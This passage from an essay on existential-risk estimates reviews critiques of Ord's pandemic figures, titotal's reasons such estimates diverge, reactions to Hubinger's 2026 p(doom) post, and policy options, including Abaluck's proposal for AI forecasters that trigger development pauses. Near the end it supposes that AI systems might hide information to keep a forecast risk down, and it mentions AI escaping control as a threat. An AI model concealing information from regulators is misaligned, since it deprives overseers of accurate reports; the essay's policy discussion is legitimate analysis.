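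Another reader pointed out that a government needs to know how much a policy would change the risk, which even an accurate estimate of the total doesn't show. With asteroids, we can ask what would happen if nobody tried to deflect one. AI development without any safety work is much harder to define, because companies try to make their systems controllable as part of making a good product. Researchers have still asked experts to compare a world with new safeguards and one without them, so the reader went too far in concluding that the probabilistic approach is useless for AI. But the reader's point is a good reason for a minister to ignore a p(doom) given alone and ask for that comparison.

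### Pandemic estimates and secrecy

In *Exaggerating the risks*, Thorstad (2023) makes a similar challenge to Ord's estimate of a 1 in 30 chance of existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics, searching the biological section of Ord's book for arguments that would support the number. The book describes undisputed accidents at secure laboratories, but these don't show that a leak could end civilisation. A thousand-page report for the US government on research that makes pathogens more dangerous modelled at most 80 million deaths and didn't mention existential risk. Ord also describes the 9,000 scientists in the Soviet weapons programme without explaining how far they were from a weapon that would change the outcome of a war.

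The book's remaining argument is that as biotechnology gets cheaper, someone who wants to kill everyone will eventually have access to it. Thorstad objects that this only addresses motive, and that Ord needed to show such a person could succeed. In Thorstad's view, an extraordinary claim needs much more evidence than a list of familiar facts.

I find this convincing as a criticism of the book's argument, but it doesn't show that the risk is low. One commenter pointed out that Ord's estimate covers the rest of the century, and that studies of amateur biology today can't tell us what amateurs will be able to do in 2085. Thorstad also claims that most experts are deeply sceptical of Ord's figure. Another commenter checked an earlier post in the series and found two papers with seven authors between them, plus a panel of four. Thorstad replied that the claim was uncontroversial, which didn't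 answer the objection. The median biorisk expert in the 2022 tournament gave a 1% chance of extinction from an engineered pathogen by 2100. That is lower than Ord's figure for a wider category of disaster, but it's hardly deep scepticism. (With only seven people behind it, that median isn't good evidence of what most experts think either.)

Biosecurity specialists have a reason to leave details out of their public case, because those details could help an attacker. The written debates in the 2022 tournament excluded the worst pathogens for the same reason. Thorstad complains that it was hard to get effective altruists to say directly what the threat is. That difficulty doesn't show whether they have good reasons for concern that they can't publish or have no good reasons.

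Secrecy can therefore explain why evidence for an estimate is missing, but it doesn't make the estimate better supported. Officials with security clearance could examine the hidden reasoning and report whether they found it persuasive, which would give the public some basis for judging the estimate. Much of the case for an estimate doesn't need to be secret. GovAI published the inputs to its model of bioterrorism without giving instructions to an attacker, and an advocate of the 1 in 30 figure could do the same.

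### Why the answers spread so widely

Experts in one survey gave estimates ranging from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10 for the chance that AI causes extinction within five years. The blogger titotal cites this range in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* and tries to explain it.

Even excellent data can be of little use for estimating the risk of the largest events. Researchers have recorded the death tolls of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over about 50 years, and the numbers follow a regular pattern in which larger attacks are rarer. To show why the result should not be believed, titotal extended this pattern to the whole human population and calculated a 3 in a billion chance that a terrorist attack causes extinction in the next 50 years. The data covers three orders of magnitude (factors of ten), and the extrapolation covers another seven. The exponent that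 describes how quickly large attacks become rarer also varied between 1.5 and 3 over the period, and across seven orders of magnitude that difference alone changes the answer by a factor of about 30 billion.

Another cause is misplaced modesty. titotal imagines someone who knows nothing about supervolcanoes and thinks it would be arrogant to be 99% sure that Yellowstone won't have a giant eruption in the next 50 years, so he puts the chance at 5%. Geologists estimate about 1 in 14,000. Ignorance of a subject is no reason to give every event in it at least a 5% chance. The same mistake could easily inflate estimates of AI risk, but there is no comparable record of past AI catastrophes to show by how much, and someone who says 1 in a million may be too low by just as much.

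Treating linked steps as unrelated can also produce a number that is far too low. In 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination, which Trump went on to win. Silver had assumed a 50% chance of surviving each of six stages and multiplied the six chances together.

The list also includes groupthink, where a respected person's early guess becomes the moderate position, and the effect of asking for odds instead of percentages. The public's median estimate of the chance of extinction was 5% when people were asked for a percentage and 1 in 15 million when they were asked for odds.

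titotal concludes that the estimates aren't informative and are more likely to confuse than to help. For the public's figures, this seems right. I wouldn't extend it to everything experts say, because most of these errors distort the level of a risk more than the expected effect of a change. The errors also don't all point one way. People may exaggerate AI risk because they have seen films about it, or play it down because they expect tomorrow to resemble today.

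### The September 2026 argument

Few people outside the field had followed these estimates before 8 September 2026, when Evan Hubinger posted his figure of more than 10%. The next day, *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) reported that there is no scientific way to determine the odds, and collected other people's estimates. The AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy has said 99.99%. Yann LeCun, who founded the company AMI Labs, considers any figure a wild guess but thinks doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Geoffrey Hinton had recently given 10–20%, also warning that such figures are guesses.

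Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, called Hubinger's figure "a hunch with a percent sign" because nobody had measured or calculated anything, and readers were being asked to trust his job title. Shendruk argued that averaging many experts' hunches wouldn't help, because it only turns many baseless numbers into one. Shendruk also argued that talk of extinction draws attention away from harm AI already does, citing a public database of more than 1,600 incidents.

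The criticism of the number's basis is fair, but some of the other criticisms are less fair. Shendruk remarks that religions have predicted the end of the world for thousands of years and have always been wrong, but nobody would have been left to record a correct prediction. The article also quotes Hubinger's "next decade" accurately and then gives his deadline as 2030, which more than doubles the implied yearly risk. If a careful critic can make that mistake within a few paragraphs, officials who hear the number second-hand will probably make it too.

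Harford asked what such forecasts are for. Some are small talk, and others are a way to get attention or build a reputation. Even an accurate forecast may not help with a decision. Planners at a mainframe computer company once carefully forecast world demand for computing power, but didn't think seriously about whether people would get it from mainframes or from laptops and games consoles. An estimated 10% chance of extinction has the same weakness, because a government can't use it to decide whether to guard against stolen models, engineered viruses or AI systems that escape control. Harford also worries that attention to AI will distract people from nuclear war and pandemics.

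Posting the number still had some value, because "AI could kill all humans" is true whether the chance is 1 in 10 or 1 in a billion, and without a number readers would have had to guess which Hubinger meant. People also interpret the same words very differently, which is a standard argument for using probabilities. They can interpret numbers differently too. Narayanan and Kapoor mention that Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, bewildered experts by describing her own 15% as techno-optimistic. The post is useful evidence of what a senior safety researcher at a leading AI company believes, which the public has an interest in knowing. It is much weaker evidence of how dangerous AI is, since it included no reasoning that an outsider could check.

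### Deciding without a single number

The smallest change would be to replace a single figure with a range. The European code already allows ranges, and Jackson and colleagues describe a method that sorts each AI risk into a band and records the assumptions and uncertainty behind it. A band stops people from arguing over whether a risk is 2% or 3%. When experts disagree by a factor of 200, it helps only if the decision would be the same across the whole range.

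Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to look for those decisions, and to prefer policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible. Cleaner indoor air would qualify, because it also prevents colds and flu. Compulsory screening of DNA orders might not, since most of its value comes from stopping rare attacks. A looser test is whether a measure is worth its cost at every estimate a reasonable person might hold. A commenter on Thorstad's essay notes that the US Federal Emergency Management Agency values a life saved at $7.5 million. The table applies that value to the answers from the survey of 77 people, for a hypothetical measure that would halve the risk of an epidemic that kills 100,000 people.

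| Yearly risk | Expected deaths a year | Value of halving the risk, per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005% (a quarter of answers were this low or lower) | 5 | $19 million |
| 0.3% (median) | 300 | $1.1 billion |
| 1% (a quarter were this high or higher) | 1,000 | $3.75 billion |

Everyone in the middle half of that panel should support a measure that costs $10 million a year. They would split over one that costs $2 billion, so the disputed estimate matters for that decision. This approach settles the cheap decisions but does little to resolve expensive ones, such as whether to pause AI development. One of Narayanan and Kapoor's readers pointed out that a policy should also be good enough if the risk turns out to be high.

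A measure meant to reduce a risk can instead increase it, and no estimate of the risk, high or low, would then justify the measure. Another commenter on Thorstad's essay, who spent 13 years on a European government's biotechnology advisory board, put US spending on anthrax research since 2001 at $40–50 billion. The commenter argued that such work adds to the danger by keeping the pathogens in circulation, and pointed out that the anthrax in the 2001 letter attacks was a strain from a US Army laboratory. A defender of biosecurity work disagreed with much of the comment but accepted this part, and thought the typical biosecurity measure had probably made people less safe.

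Fixed limits avoid probabilities by declaring some things unacceptable. Jackson and colleagues trace this idea to the treaties that ban chemical weapons, biological weapons and landmines, which prohibit the weapon and don't ask how likely it is to cause a disaster. The European code does something similar when it has companies define tiers of risk by what a model can do. A limit of this kind is easier to enforce than a probability, because testers can check whether a model has crossed it. But somebody still has to decide where to put the limit, and that depends on how dangerous they think the ability is. A limit based on the virology test alone might have been too strict, given how little AI helped novices in the laboratory trial. (The Berkeley proposal for setting limits with Bayesian networks is an attempt to connect abilities with harm.)

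Abaluck (2026), in *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, warns that limits on abilities can also come too late, because a dangerous change may already have happened in some ability that nobody measured. Abaluck proposes that regulators act on forecasts instead. An outside agency would run several AI forecasters with read-only access to every leading developer's code, training runs and research notes. They would estimate the chance of specific disasters over the next one to 12 months if a developer went ahead with its plans. If the estimate rose above a set level, the developer would have to pause, and it could resume once the forecast risk of resuming had stayed lower for a fixed period.

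The questions would be as precise as a betting contract. In one example, the forecasters estimate the chance that GPT-7, a future OpenAI model, would contribute substantially to an incident with at least 1 million deaths by June 2029 if OpenAI released it by June 2028 without stronger biological safeguards. Abaluck would first test the forecasters on more frequent events, such as model releases, scores on future benchmarks and security failures short of a disaster. They would have to do at least as well as the best human forecasters before anyone relied on them.

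This is the most ambitious use of the estimates, and most of the objections above apply to it. Predicting release dates accurately wouldn't show that the forecasters can judge the risk of a disaster with no precedent. Only regulators would see the forecasters' explanations, because they would contain trade secrets, so a company could lose billions of dollars over a number that the public can't examine. Companies or their AI systems might also hide information to keep the number down, and Abaluck suggests audits and criminal penalties to prevent this.

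The level of risk that should trigger a pause is also unsettled. Abaluck thinks a 10% chance of extinction within a year would clearly call for immediate action, but leaves lower probabilities for separate analysis. On the Forecasting Research Institute's dashboard, AI models' estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. If a regulator set the trigger between those figures, whether a pause followed would depend on which models it had picked.
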